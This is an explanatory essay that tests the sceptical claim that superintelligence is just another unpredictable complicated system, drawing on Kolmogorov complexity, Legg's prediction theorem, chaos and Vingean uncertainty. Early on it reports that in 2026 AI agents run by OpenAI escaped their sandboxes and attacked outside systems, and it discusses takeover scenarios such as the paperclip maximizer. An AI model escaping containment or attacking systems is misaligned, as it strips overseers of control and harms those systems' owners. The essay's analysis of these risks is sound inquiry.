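# Is superintelligence more than an unpredictable complicated system?

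## The argument from weather and unfinished software

Superintelligence is usually defined as a hypothetical intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest", a definition from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good had already described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could design machines better than itself, and he expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. Most people who use the word "superintelligence" today mean a machine, although Bostrom's definition would also cover an enhanced human brain or a very well organised group.

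Whether superintelligence would be dangerous became a public dispute around 2015, when Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates and Elon Musk had all voiced alarm. The dispute grew much louder in 2026, after AI agents run by OpenAI escaped their sandboxes (closed-off computing environments) and attacked outside systems. One long-standing sceptical reply, which this report calls the complication argument, is that people fear superintelligence because they cannot predict it, but unpredictability is nothing new. Nobody can say whether it will rain in a given town a month from today. Software companies release beta versions, programs they know to be unfinished, so that users will find the faults the programmers missed. On this view, a superintelligence would be another unpredictable system, and calling it "intelligent" would add little but drama.

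The argument relies mainly on the words "complicated", "unpredictable" and "intelligent", and their everyday senses are enough to begin with. A complicated system has many parts that act on one another, which makes it hard for people to describe, understand or predict. It doesn't have to be pursuing a goal. A system is unpredictable when people can't say in advance, closely enough to be useful, what it will do. Something is intelligent when it is good at working out how to get results in many different situations, including unfamiliar ones. These properties often occur together, but a system can have one without the others. A hurricane is complicated and unpredictable, but nobody thinks it is intelligent, and a coin toss is unpredictable despite having hardly any parts.

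### The four premises

Written out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. We already live with systems we cannot predict, such as the weather and software released for testing.
2. What people fear in superintelligence is that they could not predict or understand it.
3. "Intelligence" names nothing exact beyond that.
4. We manage the unpredictable systems we have, with statistics, bounds, testing and repair.

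Conclusion: superintelligence is no new kind of threat.

This is an argument from analogy. Success with storms and buggy programs is evidence about a superintelligence only to the extent that a superintelligence resembles them in whatever made the methods succeed. The argument therefore depends heavily on premise 3, which is meant to rule out a relevant difference. If "intelligence" does name something exact, and it interferes with testing and repair, a person could accept that we live with unpredictable systems and manage them well, and still reject the conclusion.

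Premise 1 is the easiest to grant. In his book *Overcomplicated*, Samuel Arbesman, a computational biologist by training, describes a day when United Airlines grounded its flights over a computer glitch, the New York Stock Exchange halted trading and the website of *The Wall Street Journal* went down. Some people suspected Russian hackers, but *The Rise of the Kluges* (2023), a review of the book, recounts that there was no attack. Arbesman thinks our systems have grown too complex to handle, and he sees that day as an early warning of worse failures. His conclusion is much gloomier than the one sceptics about superintelligence usually draw from similar evidence.

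A 2015 article in *The Washington Post* named this worry, suggesting that anyone looking for a near-term concern might consider "the opposite of superintelligence: superstupidity". Its examples are exploding rockets, deepwater oil wells that blow out and take months to reseal, and nuclear reactors that melt down. The Week's authorised, shortened reprint, *Why top scientists are so worried about intelligent machines*, keeps the passage but omits the rockets, which appear in the original wording quoted in Slashdot's *The AI Anxiety*. The article also describes the "flash crash" of 2010, when the Dow Jones index fell almost 1,000 points within minutes and then rebounded, in part because of automated, ultrafast trading programs. Boris Katz, an AI researcher at MIT, told the *Post* that people give machines power to act on rules they have not thought through, so a machine will sometimes act wrongly,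 "but not because it wants to kill you".

The remark about superstupidity is advice about priorities. It is a good reason to worry about complex systems, but it does not settle whether a more capable system would be worse. The same article reported that most full-time AI researchers thought the larger fears were premature. That judgement looks much weaker after the events of 2026, but the observation about wells, reactors and markets does not depend on it.

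Thomas Dietterich, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, had set similar priorities earlier that year. *Artificial intelligence systems more apt to fail than to destroy* (Stauth, 2015) reports Dietterich's view that the realistic risks are basic mistakes, breakdowns and cyber attacks. Cyber attacks fit this list a little less well, because someone chooses the target.

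Premise 2, about what people fear, is shakier. Unpredictability is part of the fear, but Bostrom's best-known thought experiment concerns a machine whose only goal is to make paper clips. It grows more and more powerful until it turns everything on Earth into paper clips, including people. Anyone who knew its goal could foresee roughly how this would end, though not each step, and the ending is what frightens people. *The Problem*, which argues that AI poses an extreme danger, attributes that danger to systems that substantially surpass humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones. Such a system would be alarming even to someone who had guessed its plan.

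Premise 2 is therefore at best an incomplete report of what worried people say. A sceptic can defend it by replying that talk of surpassing humans in all capacities has no definite content apart from unpredictability, but this reply repeats premise 3.

The support for premise 3 is mixed, because the people who doubt the word "intelligence" do so for different reasons. Stephen Wolfram, the physicist and software entrepreneur, once assumed that human intelligence stood apart from everything else in nature. In Edge's *AI & The Future Of Civilization* he says his scientific work changed his mind, and he takes seriously the saying that "the weather has a mind of its own". This is the weather half of the complication argument taken almost literally. But if a storm counts as having a mind, the notion is too broad to help us judge whether some minds are more dangerous than others, which leaves the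 original question unanswered. Others, such as the programmer Maciej Cegłowski in his talk *Superintelligence* (2016), complain that the definition is vague.

A third objection comes from Peter Norvig, then director of research at Google and co-author of the standard AI textbook. In *Ask Not Can Machines Think* (2015), he writes that Good's picture of an intelligence explosion "fetishizes" intelligence as a "monolithic superpower". He had recently spent an hour reading and thinking about the Middle East without finding a solution, and he was fairly sure that a mind working a thousand times faster wouldn't have found one either. Norvig doubts how much intelligence can achieve, but he assumes we know roughly what more of it would be, and he says outright that it helps with many problems. His objection therefore gives premise 3 less support than it first appears to.

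Premise 4 has the longest record behind it. Forecasters put probabilities on storms, and engineers build to withstand the storms they expect. Programmers test, release, collect reports of faults and repair them. Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, extended this confidence to AI in *Scientific American*: AI has developed gradually over decades, apocalyptic predictions have so far always failed, and so there is plenty of time to build in fail-safe systems. (The second of these reasons is weak, since nobody would be around to record a success.)

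A hospital case shows how the method works and what it needs. Epic, an American health-records company, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed highly accurate in internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed physicians with false alerts. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology*, as quoted in AI Futures Project's reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, uses the example to help explain why safety already slows the adoption of AI wherever the stakes are high, with bodies such as the US Food and Drug Administration enforcing the limits. That is evidence for premise 4. But the tool's fault was discovered in real hospitals rather than in testing before release, after patients had been harmed. People could then act on what they had learned, but only because the failure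 was small enough to leave them able to do so.

Of the people named here, Norvig comes closest to making the whole argument in one place. He agrees with pessimists that we do not know how to build large, complex AI systems safely and reliably, and adds that we do not know how to build ones without AI safely either. The internal combustion engine, for example, has served people well for 150 years but has also brought pollution, political instability over oil and a million deaths a year.

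He does ask whether AI has dangers of its own, and he considers three features. Adaptable systems learn from examples, so they can make new mistakes, which may be harder to predict than old ones. He thinks designers can learn to cope with this, as bridge builders learned to cope with crosswinds. Autonomous systems can make errors that a human in the loop might have caught, but cities accepted that tradeoff when they replaced policemen with automatic traffic lights. The third feature is universality, the idea of a machine that is intelligent about everything, and here he makes his complaint about the superpower. He compares the danger of giving a machine the wrong goal to an error made by the framers of the US Constitution. Correcting that error with the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery, took over 600,000 lives. He concludes that the world is complex and that "adding AI to the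 mix doesn't fundamentally change things".

Norvig's argument depends mostly on its comparisons, and some fit better than others. The crosswind is a weak match because it does not change in response to the bridge. The Constitution is a closer one, because people with interests of their own defended the error, and correcting it took a war. If that is the precedent for correcting a badly specified goal, it offers little comfort. Norvig argues that such trouble is old, without claiming that it is mild.

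### Two different claims

People often confuse two sceptical claims about superintelligence. The first is that the concept is incoherent because the phrase "greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains", like "the largest number", refers to nothing definite. The second is that a superintelligence would not be a new kind of threat. Only the second is the conclusion of the complication argument.

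People could face a new threat even if nobody can ever settle which domains count or how to weigh them against one another, so that Bostrom's definition never clearly applies to anything. For example, engineers might build a program that searches computer networks everywhere for openings and rewrites itself whenever somebody closes one, faster than any team of defenders can follow.

Suppose the definition of superintelligence is perfectly clear and a machine meets it by outdoing the best people in every field on an agreed list. The machine acts only when somebody asks it a question, and its occasional errors are random, like faults in an ordinary program. The concept would then be sound, but the threat would be familiar to software testers.

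Whether superintelligence poses a new danger therefore doesn't depend on how precisely the term is defined.

### Barak's essay of 2017

Boaz Barak, a theoretical computer scientist at Harvard, published a short essay in 2017 on the blog *Windows on Theory* that readers could easily take for the complication argument. It shares the weather, the software and the impatience with the word "intelligence". It does not share the conclusion. (Barak has gone on writing about AI since, and the essay should not stand in for his later views.)

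Barak takes the basic fear to be that AI will build better AI, quickly leave people behind, then develop some form of consciousness and be about as kind to us as we were to the Neanderthals. He notes that consciousness is hard to define and that people once ascribed it to the weather. They prayed to gods of the sun and sea, which made sense at the time because the weather was dangerous and seemed to change on a whim. Meteorology uncovered the basic mechanisms and let people put probabilities or bounds on the weather, though some uncertainty remained. Barak writes that the weather is now "stochastic rather than adversarial" ("stochastic" means varying by chance).

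When computer scientists can assume nothing about the inputs a program will receive, they often imagine an adversary who picks the worst ones. Barak, a computer scientist himself, applies the word "adversarial" to any technology that people understand too poorly to model in any other way. Adapting Arthur C. Clarke's line about advanced technology and magic, he proposes that a sufficiently adversarial system is indistinguishable from a conscious one. By that standard, he says, we have already built conscious machines. He also draws on two results in the theory of computation to show that people can have a program's full code and still be unable to predict what it will do. The halting problem shows that no single procedure can tell, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop. NP-complete problems are a large family for which nobody knows a fast general method.

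For Barak, the weather stopped being adversarial because we learned more about it, not because storms changed. But an adversary can also be someone who studies a defence and changes tactics to get round it, and more knowledge does not remove that kind of adversary. Police who understand burglars well still have to deal with burglars who try the back door when the front is locked. Barak's essay does not separate the two senses. The history of meteorology supports optimism about things that seem adversarial because we don't understand them, but it has no bearing on adversaries who adapt.

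He argues that since the atom bomb, humanity's power to damage itself and the planet has gone far beyond what nature can do. He adds that gadgets already improve themselves through updates, often with a feedback loop, and that progress speeds up as the economy comes to depend on moving information instead of goods. He says he is "with the alarmists" if the question is whether to worry about deploying technology that we cannot completely predict and that could have very bad consequences. Near the end, he calls the chance of creating a technology that may eventually destroy us "nontrivial".

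Barak dislikes the focus on intelligence and consciousness, and thinks that treating computer systems as a new species helps us no more than treating the weather as a god. He wrote that an algorithm already outperformed most humans on IQ tests and that one with an IQ of 300 would surely follow, but that we would learn little from this. He agrees with the AI researcher François Chollet that the individuals who changed history seldom did so by intelligence alone, and mentions William James Sidis, a child prodigy whose later life was sad. He disagrees with Chollet about whether progress is accelerating. Barak thinks it is, because people use science to build tools that speed up science. He also grants that a simulated population of average humans, if it were larger and faster than ours, would speed up discovery. This is a substantial concession, and it makes him harder to cite in support of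 premise 3, because something in those simulated people would be doing useful work, whatever one chooses to call it.

Barak therefore accepts that we already live with unpredictable systems, and he finds "intelligence" an unhelpful way to think about the next ones. He can consistently hold these views without being reassured, because a threat of a familiar type can still be the worst of that type, as the atom bomb was among explosives.

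He also stops short of premise 4. He writes that research "can and should be done" on verifying that computing systems stay within certain parameters, "whether it is Windows 10 or an AI algorithm". That work is still to be done, whereas the complication argument holds only if the methods already exist. The AI case is also harder. The makers of an operating system can list many things it must never do, such as letting one user read another's private files, but someone would first have to work out such a list for a system that acts in virtually all domains of interest.

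## How complexity differs from intelligence

A sceptic who wants to make premise 3 precise might say that "intelligence" is just a flattering word for complexity. Complexity does at least have an exact definition. Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen (2025), in *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?*, trace it to the Soviet mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, who in 1965 defined the complexity of a string of symbols as the length of the shortest program that generates it. In symbols,

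K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x },

where x is the string, U is some fixed computer and |p| is the length of the program p in bits. The number depends on the programming language, but switching languages changes it by at most a fixed amount, however long the string is. Software is itself a string of bits, so the definition covers programs as well as data.

A million zeros have very low Kolmogorov complexity, because "print 0 a million times" is a short program. A million coin tosses almost certainly have close to the maximum complexity for a string of that length, even though the string does nothing. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the counting argument. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits. At most 2ⁿ⁻ᶜ programs have n − c bits or fewer (if the definition requires every program to mark its own end), and each prints at most one string. So at most one string in 2ᶜ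 has a description that saves c bits. For a million tosses, the chance of saving even 20 bits is less than one in a million.

A chess program can fit on a few pages, in perhaps 100,000 bits, which is a tenth of the length of the random string. It needs the rules of the game and a procedure that lists every legal move, every reply to each move and so on, then chooses the move with the best guaranteed result. With unlimited time it would play perfectly. If it has only a few seconds per move, it has to stop early and score the positions by a rough rule, such as counting pieces, but it can still play well.

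AlphaZero, a game-playing system from Google DeepMind, shows a wider gap between complexity and intelligence. It learned without human games by playing against itself, starting from the rules and a learning algorithm, both simple to describe. The trained network is large and plays better than any person. But the rules, algorithm and settings form a program that generates the network, so the network's Kolmogorov complexity can't be much greater than theirs. Finzi and colleagues think that anyone who concludes from this that AlphaZero learned little or nothing is "clearly missing the mark".

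Kolmogorov complexity doesn't match the everyday idea of a complicated system well either. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, suggests in *Complexity and Intelligence* (2008) that the entire history of the universe might have a complexity of about 500 bits, if that is enough to write down the laws of physics. A single planet would have far more, because a program that printed only that planet would also have to specify where to find it. Some commenters objected that nobody knows how much information the initial state of the universe would take. The 500-bit figure is a guess, but the contrast between the universe and the planet doesn't depend on it.

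### Separating structure from noise

Several researchers have tried to revise the definition so that random noise no longer counts as complex. The physicist Charles Bennett proposed *logical depth*, which is roughly the time a computer needs to produce an object from a program close to the shortest possible. A million zeros are shallow because a short program can print them quickly. A million random bits are also shallow, because the shortest available program contains the bits and prints them. AlphaZero's network is presumably deep, because a short program would have to run millions of practice games to produce it.

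*A Unified Paradigm of Organized Complexity and Semantic Information Theory* (2016) lists two defects of logical depth. First, some highly organised objects have low logical depth because their organisation lies in the program itself, not in a long computation. Second, logical depth, like Kolmogorov complexity, is not computable in general.

A more basic problem for premise 3 is that depth describes how an object came about, not what it can do. Suppose a computer applies some simple rules to a grid of cells for a trillion steps and saves the final picture. If there is no faster way to produce that picture, it is very deep, but it isn't intelligent. The text of the chess program is shallow, because a program can print those few pages quickly, yet it plays chess when run. *Defining Complexity*, a commentary on a paper by Bennett, deliberately leaves the relation between complexity and function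 until after complexity is defined.

Other proposed fixes have the same limitation. The physicists Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd proposed counting only the information in an object's regularities, which they called *effective complexity*. In *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth*, Ay, Müller and Szkoła (2008) prove that incompressible strings are simple by this standard, as Gell-Mann and Lloyd intended. Finzi and colleagues propose "epiplexity", the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing time can extract from data. They argue that it explains better than Kolmogorov complexity why AlphaZero's training was worth doing, but warn that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee that the extracted structure will help with any particular task.

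### Legg's theorem on prediction

Complexity is therefore not enough for intelligence, but every highly intelligent system might still have to be complex. In 2006, Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, proved a theorem that supports a limited version of this idea.

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg considers programs that guess the next bit of an endless sequence of 0s and 1s. A predictor learns a sequence if, from some point on, every guess is right. It can use as much time and memory as it needs. Each sequence can be generated by some program, and its complexity is the length of the shortest such program. Legg proves that a predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to n must have a complexity of at least n, minus a constant that doesn't depend on n.

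The proof works by building a sequence to defeat the predictor.

1. Run the predictor before it has seen anything, and write down the opposite of its guess. Feed it that bit, write down the opposite of its next guess, and continue in the same way forever. The predictor is wrong every time.
2. A program can generate this sequence. It consists of the predictor and a few fixed lines that flip each guess, so the sequence is at most slightly more complex than the predictor.
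3. Now suppose the predictor can learn every sequence of complexity up to n. It cannot learn the one that was built to defeat it, so that sequence must have a complexity greater than n.
4. The predictor falls short of that sequence in complexity by no more than the few fixed lines. Its own complexity is therefore at least about n.

Letting the predictor give probabilities instead of definite guesses doesn't help, because the sequence can always continue with whichever bit the predictor rates as less likely.

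Predictors this powerful exist. Legg describes one that runs all programs of up to n bits side by side and follows one whose output matches the sequence so far. Some of those programs get stuck and never produce another bit, so Legg builds in the number of programs that keep producing output forever, which lets the predictor determine when to stop waiting for the others. That number takes about n bits to write down, which accounts for nearly all of the predictor's complexity.

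But above a certain level of complexity, nobody can prove that a particular predictor works. Suppose somebody could prove, from some consistent set of axioms, that a particular predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n. A simple program could go through all possible proofs in order, stop at the first one that certifies a predictor for level n, and print that predictor. The program needs only a fixed piece of code and the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits to write (20 bits if n is a million). The printed predictor would therefore have a complexity of little more than log₂ n, but by the theorem, it must be about n. For large n this is a contradiction, so no such proof exists. Legg estimates that this limit applies from around n = 1,000 for reasonable choices of axioms and computer. He concludes that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental.

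This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to certify a very general system completely before switching it on. But it does not rule out proofs of narrower properties, such as that a program never reads a certain file, which are closer to what Barak hoped verification would provide.

The theorem has much less to do with ordinary tasks than it may seem. A predictor fails Legg's test if there is any sequence below the limit that it cannot learn, even one constructed purely to defeat it. Many complex sequences are easy to learn. A program that always guesses 0 will learn any sequence that ends in endless 0s, however complicated the beginning. A slightly longer program can memorise a repeating block, so it would learn a gigabyte of random data repeated forever.

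Legg also shows that one fixed, short predictor can learn every sequence that some program can generate, provided the program reaches the nth bit in fewer than 2ⁿ steps. Only sequences that take longer to generate require a complex predictor, and it is hard to think of a practical task that would involve such a sequence.

The short predictor would be useless in practice because, after seeing 100 bits, it has to run every program of up to 100 bits for 2¹⁰¹ steps each, or more than 10⁶⁰ steps in total. Legg points out that the flipping argument also works if complexity includes running time, so a predictor that can predict every sequence computable within some limit on computation must itself exceed that limit. Broad predictive ability therefore requires either a long program or a lot of computation. Kolmogorov complexity does not address how much computation real problems need, which is a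 question about computational hardness.

### Can a program write a better one?

Some sceptics have used complexity to argue that an intelligence explosion of the kind Good expected is impossible. This doubt goes back at least to the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote of a "complexity barrier". According to *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007), von Neumann's search for machines that could get past this barrier led him to study self-reproduction. After decades of failures, later researchers used the term "bootstrap fallacy" for the idea that a machine could keep improving itself without limit. Those failures included AM and Eurisko, two learning programs that began well and then stopped making progress. Hall was writing long before programs could write much useful code, so the failures are now weaker evidence against unlimited self-improvement.

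An argument based on Kolmogorov complexity seems to prove the suspicion. *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes and answers a version by the Twitter user @atroyn, who defines intelligence as the ability to make correct predictions about the world. @atroyn argues that a more intelligent program captures more of the world's complexity, so it must be more complex itself. A program that improved itself would therefore have to write a successor more complex than it is. It can't do this, because running the original program produces the successor, so the original already serves as a description of it.

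The claim about successors is nearly right. As a commenter on the post notes, a program can't output another program whose complexity exceeds its own by more than a constant, which covers the instruction to run the output. This limit barely rises over many generations, because describing a later successor only requires adding its generation number.

A more intelligent program need not be more complex. The LessWrong post points out that a bad predictor can be enormously complex, because describing exactly how it goes wrong takes many bits. A commenter gives the example of a ball thrown on the Moon. One program stores a hundred measured positions and joins them with straight lines. Another calculates a parabola from the ball's starting position, its speed and the Moon's gravity. The parabola takes fewer bits to describe and predicts the path better.

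Some commenters thought @atroyn was assuming that the original program is the shortest possible for its level of accuracy. In that case a more accurate program could not be shorter, and if it were longer by more than the constant, the original could not write it. But an AI system written by people is very unlikely to be the shortest program that does what it does, so a successor could be better without being more complex.

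In 2008, Yudkowsky answered an earlier version of this argument, based on the halting problem. A program that can tell whether any given program up to a certain size will ever stop must itself be at least about that size. Some people inferred that a system sealed off from the world can never get better at mathematics, because it cannot raise its own Kolmogorov complexity. Yudkowsky replied that greater complexity may be necessary for solving all problems up to a larger size, but that adding complexity doesn't necessarily bring greater ability, since "swallowing a bucket of random bits" would also raise someone's complexity.

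He then imagines a 400-bit program that simulates a universe and takes no outside input. Life evolves there and develops science, and over trillions of years a civilisation fills the galaxies with minds far beyond ours. By definition, the whole civilisation, including everything it has learned, has a complexity of 400 bits. The programmer has a much higher complexity, but nobody would conclude that the programmer is more capable than the civilisation.

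One commenter thought this was a problem for the measure. A short program that tries every possible proof will eventually find a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, so that proof has a lower Kolmogorov complexity than Yudkowsky's post, though any mathematician would call it extremely complicated. This is a fair objection to calling the measure "complexity". Bennett's depth fits this case better, because the short program would take an immense time to find the proof. But the argument against self-improvement still fails, because a sealed system can produce deeper and deeper objects by continuing to run, even though it can't raise its Kolmogorov complexity.

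Another commenter corrected Yudkowsky, who had written that he would "drop dead of shock" if a Turing machine (a simple mathematical model of a computer) with 500 internal states could solve the halting problem for all machines of up to 50 states. Such a machine exists. It contains a description of whichever machine of up to 50 states runs longest before stopping. It runs that machine to the end and counts the steps. Any other machine in the group that is still running after that many steps will never stop. Yudkowsky conceded the point, but added that even a superintelligence would have no reliable way to identify it among the 500-state machines. Legg's unprovable predictors are likewise small and very powerful but impossible to recognise.

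The complexity argument does establish a limit. Legg's theorem shows that a sealed program can't write a successor that learns every sequence up to a level of complexity far above the program's own. Yudkowsky accepts such limits, and says that a mind without senses shouldn't be able to improve its mathematics beyond the level of his simulated civilisation. That limit would hardly reassure anyone worried about superintelligence.

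### Program length, running time and data

Much of the confusion comes from treating program length as the only thing a system could improve. Another commenter on the LessWrong post compares AlphaZero after one game of practice with AlphaZero after 10²⁰ games. Their source code differs only in the few characters that set the number of games, so they have almost the same Kolmogorov complexity. But the difference in training matters a great deal to someone who needs a strong opponent now. Kolmogorov complexity misses this difference because it doesn't count the time the less trained program would need to reach the same strength.

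Speed matters for the same reason. Hall estimated that a human-level AI running a thousand times faster than a person could read a book in one second and complete a college course in ten minutes. He distinguished speed from the question of what a system could ever learn. In practice, though, a program that finds a faster way to do its own work has improved itself, even if the new version is no more complex.

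A system cannot learn facts about the world just by running longer. If someone tosses a coin in another room, the system cannot work out how it landed by thinking more or by writing a smarter successor, because someone has to look at the coin. The commenter who made the AlphaZero comparison considers this the part of @atroyn's argument that is true.

But AI systems can take in information from outside. Their makers train them on huge quantities of text, and many can search the internet or run experiments. As new data arrives, the combined complexity of a program and its stored data can keep growing even if the program itself doesn't change. An interpreter, a program that runs other programs, is an extreme case because it can be quite short and still run a program of any complexity that someone gives it. The proof about successors applies only to a program that takes in nothing from outside.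 One reader complained that @atroyn's argument would also show that evolution is impossible and that a child with a growing brain can't learn. @atroyn could reply that evolution and children take in information from their surroundings, but AI systems do too.

A sceptic therefore can't defend premise 3 by replacing "intelligence" with "complexity". Random noise is nearly as complex as its length allows, yet it has no ability. Legg's theorem makes complexity necessary only for a predictor that must eventually succeed on every sequence up to a given level of complexity, including sequences that nobody could compute in practice. Premise 3 might still be right, because "intelligence" could mean something other than complexity without having an exact meaning.

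## Four reasons a system can be unpredictable

According to premise 2 of the complication argument, people fear superintelligence because they could not predict it. But people fail to predict things for different reasons. Forecasters can't say whether it will rain in a month because small errors in their measurements grow. Testers can't say when a program will crash because they haven't found the fault yet. Some calculations have no shortcut, so nobody can know the result until someone has done every step. And a weak chess player can't guess a grandmaster's next move because the grandmaster sees more in the position. People can still predict something in all these cases, but the weak chess player can predict that they will lose.

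### Chaos

A chaotic system follows fixed rules with no element of chance, but small differences at the start grow exponentially, so any error in measuring its present state eventually ruins the forecast. In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) works through a simplified case in which a ball bounces, without losing speed, between three round disks arranged in a triangle on a flat, frictionless table. Each disk has radius R = 2 cm, and the gap between any two disks is L = 5 cm.

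Suppose the ball could take either of two parallel paths towards a disk, a tiny distance d apart. Because the disk is round, the two paths meet its surface at slightly different angles. The difference is at least d/R, and more if the ball strikes a glancing blow. Bouncing doubles it, so the paths leave the disk at an angle of at least 2d/R to each other. By the time they have crossed the gap to the next disk, they are at least (2L/R) × d apart. With Heninger's numbers, 2L/R is 5, so after N collisions

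d_N ≥ 5ᴺ × d₀.

If a player knows the ball's starting position to one part in a million of the disk's radius, the error reaches the size of the radius when 5ᴺ is a million, after about nine collisions. Measuring a million times more precisely extends the forecast by only about nine more. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, call these logarithmic returns, because each equal extension of the forecast requires multiplying the precision by the same factor again.

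The second factor of a million isn't achievable. It would mean locating the ball to within the width of an atomic nucleus, when the surfaces of the ball and the disks are made of atoms thousands of times wider. Heninger calculates that an initial error of one atom's width grows to 2.4 cm after 12 collisions, enough to miss a disk altogether, and he concludes that no intelligence could predict the ball for longer than that. He relies partly on Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which limits how exactly anything can have both a position and a velocity. For an 80-gram steel ball, that limit is far smaller than the width of an atom, so his figure of 12 is a little low as a theoretical limit, but reaching the quantum limit would add only about ten collisions.

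The weather behaves similarly. In the AI weather models that *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) examines, errors grow exponentially for the first five to eight days, doubling roughly every 33 to 37 hours. At 35 hours per doubling, an error becomes 28 times larger in a week. Halving today's measurement error would extend the forecast by only about a day and a half.

Meteorologists have long put the outer limit of weather prediction at about two weeks. People usually credit this figure to Edward Lorenz, a founder of chaos theory, but *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) traces it to Jule Charney and colleagues. The limit is stricter than in pinball because errors in small features of the atmosphere, such as single clouds, grow faster than errors in large ones, such as storm systems. Each improvement in detail therefore extends the forecast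 by less than the one before, and no amount of detail can extend it past a certain point.

That limit is now in dispute. For past dates, the same study adjusted the starting conditions in GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model, until its forecasts stayed accurate for at least 33 days. Nobody could have issued those forecasts at the time, because finding the right adjustments required knowing how the weather turned out. The same starting conditions helped less in a second model, Pangu-Weather, which suggests that the adjustments partly corrected GraphCast's own errors. The result is still good evidence that two weeks isn't a fundamental limit.

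A system's statistics usually remain predictable long after forecasts of its specific behavior fail. Heninger and Johnson wrote in 2023 that after about ten days, weather simulations did worse than a guess based on past climate data for the same place. A forecaster who can't say whether it will rain on a particular day next month can still say how often it rains at that time of year.

Some chaotic systems are exceptions, either because they settle into quite different patterns depending on how they start or because their statistics drift unpredictably. Premise 4, the claim that we already manage unpredictable systems, therefore doesn't automatically hold even for systems that nobody would call intelligent.

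### Faults that nobody has found

Software bugs are unpredictable in a more ordinary way. Suppose a subscription program sets each renewal date by adding one to the year. It works until somebody signs up on 29 February. The program then looks for 29 February in a year that doesn't have one and crashes, as it will every time it gets that input. The crash may surprise everyone in the company, but a programmer who had read that line of code with leap years in mind could have predicted it to the day.

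The program is unpredictable only to people who haven't found the fault. A tester who has found it can predict what her colleagues can't. The unpredictability doesn't come from a growing error, so better measuring instruments aren't needed. The progress in meteorology that Barak described came largely from reducing this kind of ignorance. The remaining uncertainty about next month's weather is largely due to chaos, and learning more about how storms work will not remove it.

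Looking in the right place can still be very hard. A piece of code that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests per second would take about 10²² years. Testers have to try a sample and reason about the rest. They can also track how often new faults appear. If users of a beta version report fewer new faults each week, the next week will probably bring few as well, provided the users keep doing much the same things. Past results can mislead when conditions change, as with Epic's sepsis tool, which did well in internal validation but badly in hospitals.

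Once somebody finds a fault, they can usually repair it for good, which makes software the most encouraging example for premise 4.

### Calculations without a shortcut

A person can know everything about a program and its input and still be unable to say what it will do. Sometimes, though, it is possible to predict the result without working through every step. In Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), a coin lies heads up on a table and turns over once a minute. After a hundred minutes it will show heads again, because a hundred is even.

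Stephen Wolfram argues that many processes have no such shortcut, which he calls *computational irreducibility*. One of his examples is a row of black and white cells that changes step by step. At each step, if a cell or its right-hand neighbour is black, the cell takes the opposite colour to its left-hand neighbour. Otherwise it copies its left-hand neighbour. If the row starts with a single black cell, the sequence of colours that cell goes through looks random. Nobody knows how to find its colour after a billion steps without doing roughly as much work as running every step, though nobody has proved that there is no quicker way.

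The starting row is known exactly, and two people who run the rule will get identical results, so the unpredictability doesn't come from measurement. Someone with a faster computer can predict what a slower one will show by finishing first. Even without a faster computer, the large-scale behaviour may be predictable. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) cites work by Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld, who found that some irreducible processes become predictable when one describes them without the small details.

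Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Rice published in 1953, establishes a stronger limit. If some programs behave in a certain way, such as printing the word "launch" at some point, and others don't, then no single procedure can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether it behaves that way.

To see why, suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will ever print "launch". Given any program P, we could write a new program that runs P with its output switched off and then prints "launch". The new program prints the word if and only if P stops, so the checker could tell us whether any program stops. This is the halting problem, and no procedure can solve it for all programs.

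But nobody needs to check all programs. A program whose only instruction is to print "hello" will never print "launch", as anyone can see by reading it. Programmers can also restrict themselves to constructions that are easy to check, such as loops that run a fixed number of times. A checker can also answer "don't know", and engineers can refuse to install any program it fails to clear, though they will reject some harmless ones. Researchers have used careful design and machine-checked proofs to verify real software, including seL4, the core of an operating system.

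Yampolskiy quotes a stronger claim from Iyad Rahwan and Manuel Cebrian, who study the behaviour of machines. They write that there are fundamental limits on verifying that a particular piece of code will always behave as desired, unless we run it and observe what happens. This is nearly backwards. One run can't establish what a program will always do, because it covers only one input and may never finish, whereas a proof sometimes can. Whether anyone can produce useful proofs about a very large neural network is a serious practical question, but Rice's theorem doesn't answer it.

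### A more skilful opponent

The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge never wrote the story he considered important, about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence. When he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell rejected it in a letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge could only have given such a character clever plans that he could think of himself.

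Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online encyclopedia about AI alignment, applies the point to Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. If its programmers could have predicted every move it would make, they could have played as well as it did by making those moves. They gave up the ability to predict every move when they built a program that played better than they did. But they still knew it would try to win, and they had good reason to expect it to beat most people. Vingean uncertainty means being unable to predict a more capable agent's actions while being able to predict that it will reach its goal.

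You can believe that somebody is skilled and still be unable to predict what they will do next. Yudkowsky considers a chess game between Kasparov and a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell their styles apart, so in any position he would make the same guess about either man's next move. His belief that Kasparov is better is about who will win, and it is wrong if Mr. G keeps winning.

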